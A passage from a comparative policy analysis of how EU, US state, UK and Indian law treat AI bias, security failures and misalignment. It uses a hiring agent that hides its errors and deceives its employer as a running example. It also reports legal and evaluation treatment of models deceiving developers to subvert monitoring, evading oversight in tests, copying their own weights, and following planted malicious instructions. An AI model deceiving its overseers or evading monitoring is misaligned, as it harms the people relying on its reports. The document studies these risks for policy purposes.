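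*Article 15* covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and is where the Act comes closest to mixing the failures. A provider must make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, such as a file that will not open. It must also protect the system against outsiders who try to change its outputs, including through inputs designed to make a model err, such as white text in a CV. The article places a requirement on bias between these two. If a system keeps learning in use, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs become its future training data. Otherwise, the hiring agent might learn from its own past selections and rank the same group lower each year.

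These duties share an article but are worded separately, so a penetration test would not satisfy the duty on feedback loops. Lawyers still find the article hard to apply. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 and in the corresponding rules for models.

The employer has lighter duties than the provider. It must follow the provider's instructions, keep the agent's logs and assign competent people to oversee the agent. It does not have to repeat the provider's examination of the data.

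EU legislators consider all three failures already covered by the high-risk requirements. Recital 37 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, lists bias, "unpredictable model behaviour" and vulnerability to attack among the risks that the requirements address. Unpredictable behaviour is broader than misalignment, and a model can pursue the wrong goal predictably. But the list shows that the legislators did not mean to leave unintended behaviour to the model developers alone.

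### What makers of the most capable models must do

*Article 55* gives providers of models with systemic risk four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the EU
- document serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

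The cybersecurity duty covers model theft. There is no separate robustness duty like the one in Article 15, so the software firm is mainly responsible for dealing with text hidden by an applicant.

Article 55 covers alignment and loss of control through the term "systemic risk", without using either phrase. The term means a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models and could have serious effects at scale. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (August 2026) gives loss of control as an example, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Companies must comply with Article 55, and can show that they do by following the EU's voluntary code of practice.

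Article 55 might also cover bias, because discrimination threatens fundamental rights and one model used by thousands of employers could spread the same bias widely. But the risk has to be specific to advanced capabilities. A model developer could argue that hiring bias is an ordinary risk, to be dealt with under Article 10, because Gao and colleagues found a preference for White-sounding names in an old, fairly weak model and not in newer ones. Loss of control fits the definition much more easily.

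An amended rule requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. The software firm could therefore ask the AI company how often its model conceals errors. This may be the most practical link between the two regimes, if a small customer has enough bargaining power to get a useful answer.

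### The fines

The Act sets the same maximum fine for both groups. Under Article 99, a company that breaches its high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 101 sets the same limits for providers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission can impose the fine only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

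For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum fine for a high-risk breach is the lower of the two figures. A software firm of that size with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to €600,000, and a model developer with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. The Omnibus extended this lower maximum to "small mid-cap" companies, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as firms with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets.

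National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, while the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the models. The AI Office also supervises systems that a company or its corporate group builds on its own model, with some exceptions. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. That is a small staff to examine companies with thousands of engineers, although there are only a few such companies to supervise.

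### How the Omnibus changed the order

Under the original Act, most high-risk duties would have started on 2 August 2026, the same day as the European Commission's power to fine model providers. The Omnibus separated the two dates by delaying the high-risk duties. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and was to enter into force three days later, about a week before the old deadline.

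| Date | What starts |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Most bans on particular practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | European Commission's power to enforce the model duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

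The duties for hiring software will therefore start 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products, originally due to start in August 2027, will start a year later. If the software firm puts its hiring agent on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only once the firm significantly changes the agent's design. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private employer could lawfully go on using an unexamined hiring agent for years, though software that never changes significantly is rare.

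The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules but not the duties on model providers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out during the negotiations that postponing the high-risk rules would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over model providers. Under a separate transition period, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

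The EU enforces duties on loss of control before most of its AI-specific duties on bias. One would expect the opposite order if lawmakers only favoured whatever is easiest to measure. But the order is only weak evidence that they consider loss of control more important. They said they delayed the bias duties because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. Model providers could already use the code of practice, so their duties did not have to wait for a standard.

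People who suffer discrimination also have some protection in the meantime. EU equality law already forbids discriminatory hiring, whether a person or a program makes the decision, and data protection law limits fully automated decisions. Some of the Act's bans, such as those on social scoring and on inferring protected characteristics from biometric data, took effect six months before the model duties. But until December 2027, applicants have no rule that requires the software firm to look for bias before anyone complains.

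The Omnibus does make it easier to check for bias. An employer who wants to compare selection rates by ethnicity needs to know the applicants' ethnicity, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such data. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use it in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. All of these providers and deployers may use sensitive data only if it is strictly necessary and anonymised or synthetic data has proved inadequate. They must also restrict access to the data, not pass it on, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

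Article 4a does not require these other companies to test for anything. An employer may now compute the ratio of 0.60 for its hiring agent, but it does not have to.

### Colorado's retreat on algorithmic discrimination

In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law, which was mainly about bias. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The act never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it, and Compliance Hub reports that the US Justice Department joined the suit and that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. The state legislature then replaced the act by votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House.

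Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces Colorado's AI Act, on 14 May 2026. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law applies only to automated technology used in "consequential decisions" and drops the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also drops the requirement for annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Companies will still have to disclose their use of such tools and keep records. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the start date, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

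Discrimination itself remains illegal. The Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* explains that a developer or deployer may be liable under existing anti-discrimination law, in proportion to its share of the fault. A contract cannot shift liability that arises solely from a company's own actions. The employer would presumably bear most of the blame if it told the hiring agent to mark down career gaps, but the blame would shift to the software firm if the firm had trained the agent on skewed records.

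Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. If each applicant counts as a separate violation, as Colorado's general consumer law provides, an employer that fails to inform 50 applicants could face up to $1 million in penalties. Those penalties would be for the missing notices, and an employer could send every notice on time without ever comparing selection rates.

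The repeal also removed one of the few ways NIST's voluntary framework had legal force. Under the 2024 act, a company could have used compliance with the framework as part of its legal defence. GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, notes that the new law offers no such defence.

Other state rules on bias remain in place despite Colorado's retreat. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that result in discrimination, and California's employment regulations have covered automated decisions since October 2025. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools. Texas forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but unequal results alone do not prove that intent. An employer using the hiring agent that learned from skewed records would probably violate the Illinois rule but not the Texas one.

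### Frontier laws in California and New York

While Colorado was weakening its law on bias, two larger states put duties on the developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Alston & Bird. Davis Polk reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

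Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. That is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The main duties apply to developers of these models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Both laws leave developers to set their own public safety standard and penalise them for departing from it, but neither specifies how safe a model must be.

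SB 53 has the most specific binding language on misalignment in any of the four jurisdictions. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. A developer must report, among other things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, if this results in death or bodily injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
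- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A security failure, loss of control and one form of misalignment, deception, each have a separate entry. The deception entry applies even if no one has been hurt, so a developer may have to report a misaligned model before it does damage.

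The hiring agent would fall far below all of these thresholds, because it deceives the employer about a few CVs and puts nobody's life at risk. Colorado's new law would not directly cover this behaviour either, because it concerns disclosure and records rather than the agent's honesty. American state law therefore covers discrimination by ordinary systems and catastrophe from the most advanced ones. Everyday misalignment fits neither category, though it may still break an older law on discrimination, fraud or negligence.

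New York legislators weakened their frontier AI law before it took effect, as Colorado's did with their bias law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of that revenue, while the EU's cap is 3%.

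New York's Department of Financial Services may regulate frontier AI developers more strictly than the statute's penalties suggest. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the department received broad powers to make and enforce rules. It could use them to clarify what the statute leaves vague.

Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws and proposals, which focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception. Laws on bias came before the frontier laws, which are recent. The duty that Colorado repealed was more demanding than most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require, because it would have required companies to take care to prevent a harm. The two frontier laws mostly require companies to publish plans and report what went wrong.

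### Federal rules and the attempt to pre-empt the states

Congress has passed no general AI law, so federal duties come from older statutes. Title VII binds employers who use AI to hire, with or without the four-fifths rule. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintended discrimination. Applicants can still sue, as those in the Workday case are doing, but they can expect less help from the government.

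Federal agencies face stricter rules for their own use of AI. In April 2025, a White House budget office memorandum required them to test "high-impact" systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them and provide human oversight. An agency that used the hiring agent would have to meet these conditions or stop using it. A separate order in July 2025 directed agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. In that order, "bias" means political slant, which comparing selection rates would not detect.

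No US federal statute requires a private developer to test for misalignment. Soares reports that in July 2026 US lawmakers were proposing that developers be able to suspend or shut down their models when facing severe risks.

The Trump administration has tried to limit state regulation of AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order cannot itself override state law, which only Congress or a court can do. GLACIS notes that neither had done so by June 2026, despite a Justice Department task force and a White House proposal in March.

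The order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, on the grounds that it might force models to give false results. Hochul signed the RAISE Act within days of the order, and SB 53 took effect on schedule. So far, federal pressure appears to have weakened duties on bias more than those on loss of control. But Colorado's legislators were already trying to revise their law before the order, so federal pressure is not solely responsible.

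### The UK: old laws and a bill that has not arrived

The five principles in the UK white paper have no legal force of their own. Regulators apply them through their existing powers, which are far stronger for bias than for misalignment.

An employer in Britain who used the biased hiring agent could break the Equality Act 2010. The Act forbids indirect discrimination, which occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it. Marking down career gaps could qualify, because more women than men take time off to raise children. An employment tribunal can award unlimited compensation. But the applicant has to bring the case, and she may never learn that software rejected her.

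Data protection law covers much of the security problem. A company must protect personal data with appropriate technical measures, and the Information Commissioner can fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover for serious breaches. The employer could be liable if hidden text in one applicant's CV made the agent reveal other applicants' details, but data protection law would help much less if the text only got that applicant an interview.

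Only scattered rules in particular sectors cover misalignment. Investment firms that trade by algorithm must have a kill switch that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once. This binding duty to keep control of an automated system has applied since January 2018. No comparable rule applies to a hiring agent or to the company that trained its model. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour, but developers give it access voluntarily.

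The government promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models. In September 2026, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. In a speech on 30 November, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Andy Burnham urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to pursue an international "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

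*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, published by Business Quarter in December 2026, reported that Burnham had indicated these international principles should come before a British bill. The bill therefore remains a proposal. The prime minister now gives loss of control more prominence than the white paper did, but a developer who loses control of a model still breaks no AI-specific law. British applicants who suffer discrimination can already go to a tribunal.

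### India: voluntary guidelines over binding sector rules

The Government of India's guidelines are voluntary. Even their recommendation to require human oversight has no legal force until a ministry or regulator makes it a rule. Binding duties come from existing law and cover bias, security failures and misalignment very unevenly.

NITI Aayog derived its principles from constitutional guarantees that mainly bind the state, so a government department that used the biased hiring agent could face a constitutional challenge. Private employers are subject to narrower statutes, such as those on sex discrimination in recruitment and the rights of disabled people. India has no general law against private employers discriminating by caste or religion, so an agent that ranked applicants from one caste lower might break a principle in the guidelines without breaking a statute.

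Security is better covered. The Information Technology Act 2000 penalises unauthorised access to computers. Since 2022 the national cyber response agency, CERT-In, has required organisations to report many types of incident, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, which the government is bringing into force in stages, sets penalties of up to 2.5 billion rupees for failing to protect personal data.

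Finance is the only field with a binding duty that clearly covers misalignment. In February 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India made the firms it regulates solely responsible for the output of any AI tools they use. A broker whose AI agent invented figures could not blame the agent's maker, so it would have a strong reason to check the agent's reports against the agent's logs. In the same month, the regulator required stock exchanges to be able to halt orders from a particular trading algorithm, a measure similar to the circuit breakers that the guidelines later recommended. Neither rule mentions alignment, but both cover misaligned systems because they apply to whatever an automated system does, regardless of the cause.

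### Binding, voluntary or absent

The table shows the position in early December 2026. "Absent" means the jurisdiction has no specific duty for that failure, although general laws on fraud or negligence may still apply.

| Jurisdiction | Bias | Security failure | Misalignment or loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Binding: equality law now; AI Act duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Binding: model duties enforceable now; high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Binding: model duties enforceable now; oversight of high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 |
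| US, federal | Binding: Title VII, with weaker enforcement | Voluntary for most private developers: NIST framework | Absent for private developers; human oversight binding on federal agencies |
| Colorado | Binding: anti-discrimination law now; disclosure from January 2027; duty to prevent bias repealed | Absent from the AI law | Absent |
| California | Binding: employment rules | Binding on large frontier developers since January 2026 | Binding on large frontier developers since January 2026, for catastrophic risks |
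| New York | Binding: anti-discrimination law; audits in New York City | Binding on large frontier developers from January 2027 | Binding on large frontier developers from January 2027, for catastrophic risks |
| UK | Binding: Equality Act 2010 | Binding where personal data are involved | Voluntary for model developers; binding in algorithmic trading |
| India | Binding on the state; partly binding on private employers | Binding: incident reports and data protection | Voluntary; binding in parts of finance |

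## What happened when the failures were put on separate lists

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess "systemic risks" but does not list them. The EU code of practice does, and its drafters changed the list between versions. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination alongside loss of control. Four months later, the drafters had moved discrimination to a weaker second list, and in the final text it is one example among many. In the same months, the British and American governments changed the remits of their AI safety institutes. The British institute dropped bias from its remit, and American officials redefined the word.

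### Four versions of the EU list

Independent experts wrote the code at the European Commission's request, with comments from about 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and officials. The Commission published their first draft on 14 November 2024. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the draft listed six types of systemic risk: cyber offences; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; the automated use of models for AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination.

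The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, thought even this list favoured the wrong risks. In its *Code of Practice First Draft CDT submission* (2024), CDT Europe objected that discrimination was listed last and described narrowly, despite ample evidence of bias in existing models. It considered loss of control vague and poorly supported by evidence, and warned that work on it could divert smaller developers' resources from known problems. It wanted the drafters to drop the qualifiers "large-scale", which might lead developers to neglect small minorities, and "illegal", because it was unclear how anti-discrimination law applies to AI models.

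The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 19 December 2024, lists "large-scale, illegal discrimination" as one of five risks that every provider has to assess. Its examples include the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions and a model that passes illegal discriminatory patterns on to many products built on it. The hiring agent would be a typical case if thousands of employers used it.

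The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 11 March 2025, moved discrimination from the main list to an appendix of risks "for potential consideration", along with privacy, critical infrastructure and child sexual abuse material. It also restored the name "loss of control", which the second draft had changed to "loss of human oversight", because readers had found the old name clearer.

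The final code, published on 10 July 2025, kept the same four required risks. The relevant part, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists misalignment first among the possible causes of loss of control.

| Version | Risks that every provider has to assess | Where discrimination appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; discrimination | Main list |
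| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; manipulation; discrimination; loss of human oversight | Main list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; manipulation; loss of control | Second list, "for potential consideration" |
| Final code, July 2025 | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; manipulation | An example of a risk that providers draw on when looking for others |

### What follows from being on the required list

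The second list is slightly more binding than critics often suggest by calling it optional. The third draft required a provider to add a risk from it if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Under the final code, the provider instead compiles a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, examines their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic for its model. The provider has to treat the four specified risks as systemic from the start, without going through this procedure.

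A provider has to do much the same work on a risk however it was identified. The provider must write scenarios for how the harm could occur, run state-of-the-art evaluations, estimate the harm's probability and severity, and keep monitoring after release. It can release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

The developer normally makes that judgement by setting risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability. At least one tier must be above anything the model has reached. For loss of control, a tier might be the ability to complete a forbidden task in more than 10% of trials without setting off the developer's monitoring. If the newest model manages this in 2% of trials, it has not reached the tier. The developer must still describe the safeguards it would need if a model did, and estimate when a future model will.

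Providers must use tiers for the four specified risks, but for a risk they have added themselves, they may choose another criterion if tiers are unsuitable. This makes sense for bias, which is a tendency rather than a capability. A maximum gap in callback rates between names would probably be more useful than a tier.

Outside evaluation also applies to every identified risk, including those a provider adds. A model is exempt if it is similar to, and no riskier than, one already assessed as safe. A provider is also exempt if it searches early for qualified evaluators, such as through a public call open for 20 business days, and cannot find any.

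The two lists therefore differ mainly in who decides whether work on a risk has to start. If an AI company concludes that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, it need not write a scenario, run a test or set a limit, and outside evaluators have no bias assessment to carry out. The company cannot rule out loss of control in the same way. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, Torchio and Goodgeri (2025) welcome the final version for no longer distinguishing between systemic risks, but this overstates the change. They do note that a provider must document how it looked for other risks, so the AI Office could object to a poor reason for leaving discrimination out.

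The final code also lists "discriminatory bias", along with "misalignment with human intent", among the model tendencies that can be sources of systemic risk. Of the two, only misalignment leads to a risk that every provider must assess.

### Why the drafters moved discrimination

The drafters gave two reasons in the third draft. They had "sharpened" the main list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those of the most advanced models. They also considered some of the removed risks serious but thought other laws dealt with them better, naming the AI Act's rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the EU's two main laws on large online companies, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

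A third reason may have been to make compliance easier. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, an open letter from more than a dozen organisations and individuals, quotes a defence of the change, that it made compliance "as easy as possible" by following safety frameworks many companies already used. The signatories replied that all but one of those frameworks failed to address human rights meaningfully. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) reports that a participant at a workshop on the code spoke of reducing requirements so that Europe would not miss out on innovation.

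If the list followed company practice, that helps explain why loss of control stayed on it despite being much harder to measure than bias. The leading developers had already included loss of control in their own frameworks. Some signatories of the letter, such as The Future Society, also work on risks from advanced AI, so the letter was not simply one camp protesting against another.

### Testing the legal argument

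Article 3(65) of the AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on areas such as safety and fundamental rights. And it must be able to spread at scale through the products built on the models.

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that the drafters read the first condition too narrowly. In CDT's view, the deciding factor is the scale of a model's impact, and a widely used model amplifies old harms as well as new ones. The open letter adds that the Act also lets the Commission classify a model as posing systemic risk because of its impact.

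The wording weighs against CDT's reading. The phrases about reach and fundamental rights explain why an impact is significant but do not replace the first condition. The Commission's power to classify models by impact concerns which models have extra duties, while Article 3(65) concerns which risks those duties cover. A harm that comes purely from a model's popularity seems to fail the first condition.

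That still leaves open what "specific" means. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish three readings:

- The whole category of risk must be new to the most advanced models. This would exclude almost everything, including cyberattacks, because older models can help with those too.
- The level of risk, meaning probability combined with severity, must be significantly higher in the most advanced models.
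- The risk must come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if weaker models share them. Writing text would count, so large-scale discrimination could too.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broad rule but conclude that the second reading prevails, partly because the AI Office's guidelines are written on the assumption that high-impact capabilities do not include ordinary text generation. If an old model and a new one both wrongly reject 2 in 100 applicants from a minority, the new model's errors are not a systemic risk on that reading, however bad they are for the applicants. They could be a systemic risk if the new model wrongly rejected 6 in 100.

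The evidence is mixed on whether bias gets worse as models improve. CDT cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. Gao and colleagues' hiring tests showed no such simple trend. The effect seems to depend on the model and the kind of bias.

A provider needs test results to know whether its model's bias is specific to advanced capabilities, but the code requires a full evaluation only after the provider has decided that it is. As a result, a company that never tested its model for bias could leave discrimination out in good faith.

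CDT could also have argued more forcefully that employers hand over a whole decision only to a model capable enough to make it. An agent that reads, scores and rejects applicants without supervision needs fairly advanced capabilities, even if its biases are old. But many cheaper models can now do this work too, so the argument weakens as the technology spreads.

Recital 110 supports CDT's position more than Article 3(65) does, because its explanation of systemic risk mentions both discrimination and alignment. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, one of whom worked on the Act in the European Parliament, write that legislators took the passage almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, which the G7 countries agreed for developers of advanced AI. The final Code of Practice even cites Recital 110 as a basis for its four specified risks.

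But a recital cannot override an article, and this one mostly reports which risks international bodies have asked developers to watch. It also mentions major accidents and harm to privacy, which are not on the main list either. Together, the two texts allowed the drafters to leave discrimination off the list but did not require it. The second draft had quoted the same definition and still listed discrimination.

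### Do other laws cover the rest?

CDT finds gaps in each of the drafters' four laws. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and a model developer may not run a platform or search engine. The Digital Markets Act covers designated "gatekeeper" companies and does not require them to assess effects on fundamental rights. The GDPR protects personal data, but regulators are still working out how it applies to AI models.

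For discrimination, the AI Act itself matters most. Its duties on bias fall on makers of high-risk systems, who often cannot change the underlying model. CDT points out that Article 9 covers only risks the maker can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information. The third draft required model providers to document how they looked for bias in their training data, but not to share that documentation with the firms building on their models.

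The high-risk duties will cover the hiring agent, but they may not apply at all when an employer uses the same model to draft references for departing staff. If the model writes warmer references for men, perhaps only equality law applies, and the people affected would have trouble discovering the pattern.

The drafters had a reasonable point about testing, though. A model developer cannot test every use its customers will find, while the firm that sells a hiring tool knows what the tool is for. But only the model developer can change the training, so neither firm can find and fix every problem alone.

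The drafters' second reason is now weaker. The Digital Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties, so the main AI-specific protection the drafters referred to is still not in force.

The code does not appear to have changed since July 2025. According to the law firm BCLP, the AI Office will review it at least every two years, so the first review would be due by mid-2027. Torchio and Goodgeri want that review to add discrimination to the list of systemic risks. The experts who chaired the drafting would probably resist this. In a statement published with the final text, they urged the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

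### The UK takes bias out of its institute's remit

The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models, and its founding document named four priorities. One was loss of control, and another was societal impacts, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The institute did some work on bias, reporting in February 2024 that an image generator asked for "a poor white person" produced mostly non-white faces.

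On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or enable fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

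The institute kept working on misalignment, even though most of those examples are crimes that people commit with AI. In April 2025 its researchers published RepliBench, a set of 65 tasks for measuring whether a model could copy itself, for instance by obtaining computing power or extracting its own weights. The institute's May research agenda included autonomous systems, alignment and control, which means preventing a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned, for example by having a second model monitor its actions. In July the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers, with partners including Anthropic and Canada's AI safety institute.

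Kyle presented the change as a renewed focus and said the institute's work would stay the same. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. That is broadly true of its largest projects but hard to reconcile with its founding document. The instruction to stop working on bias also suggests that the institute had done some work on it.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was deeply concerned that the new remit explicitly excluded bias. One argument for the exclusion is that Britain already has regulators for discrimination. In 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office audited makers of AI recruitment tools and issued almost 300 recommendations. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from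 their names.

These audits were probably more useful to job applicants than anything the institute had published on bias. But the Information Commissioner examines products already in use, and mainly how they handle personal data. The institute can test the most advanced models before release, and no other British public body has taken over testing them for bias at that stage.

The new name also grouped misalignment with security and separated bias from both. "Security" in the institute's title now covers weapons, crime and models that escape human control, although only some of these involve an attack on an AI system. The UK white paper had already grouped the failures in much the same way.

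### The US redefines bias

The US AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, said its job was to deal with risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. In its agreement with the outside researchers in its consortium, it encouraged research into models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent the researchers a new version of the agreement. NIST had removed the references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness, and now asked the researchers to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

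In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is meant to agree voluntary tests with developers, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour. Lutnick's announcement did not mention discrimination, individual rights or loss of control, so in this case the separation at first left out both bias and misalignment.

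In July 2025, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* brought loss of control back into policy indirectly. The plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defence. It recommends a research programme on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead the programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The plan treats this as a matter of reliability and never uses the phrase "loss of control", but alignment researchers would recognise much of the work. It sets no budget for the programme, so the programme's size depends on later decisions.

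The same plan directs NIST to revise its risk management framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". Read narrowly, this would remove little, because NIST could delete the passage on prioritising diversity, equity and inclusion in the teams that manage AI risk and keep the framework's heading on harmful bias. Goswami and colleagues expect the revision to affect the framework's treatment of fairness and bias too.

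On the day the plan came out, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, the purchasing order that treats bias as political slant. Its two "Unbiased AI Principles" are truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Neutrality means that the developer has not intentionally built partisan judgements into the model's answers. The order's main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings. In a December 2025 memorandum, the budget office told agencies to put the principles into their contracts, and a company that breaks them may have to pay for its model's removal.

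The order objects to discrimination by race or sex, but also to models that incorporate concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". NIST's framework, by contrast, calls for developers to manage systemic bias. A supplier whose hiring agent ranked one group lower because of skewed records would have a good defence under the order, since it did not intend the result, but one that adjusted its model to close the gap might worry more about losing the contract. It is unclear whether an agency would object to the adjustment, but a cautious company could decide not to close the gap.

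CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek shows how American evaluators now test for bias. They counted how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party, and found that DeepSeek's models did so about four times as often as American ones. They also tested security, and found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The evaluators did not compare how the models treated different groups of people.

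### India keeps one broad remit

India created its AI Safety Institute in January 2025, a few weeks before Britain dropped "safety" from the name of its own. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, set it up as a network of universities and other partners under the "Safe and Trusted AI" part of the national AI programme. The institute does not list bias and loss of control separately.

The first eight projects the programme funded, chosen in 2024, included work on reducing bias, privacy, explainable AI, auditing algorithms and a tool for assessing fairness. A second round in 2025 funded three projects on detecting deepfakes, one on gender bias in language models for agriculture, and one on penetration testing. Judging by their titles, none of the 13 is mainly about alignment or loss of control, although the Government of India's guidelines list loss of control as a risk.

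India's choices fit its circumstances, because it has many languages and social groups for which foreign developers test their models poorly, and few companies that train frontier models. A project on bias in farming advice can help people soon, while British and American institutes already study whether models can copy themselves. Still, India's case shows that a broad remit does not guarantee work on every risk it covers.

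### Which risk lost its place

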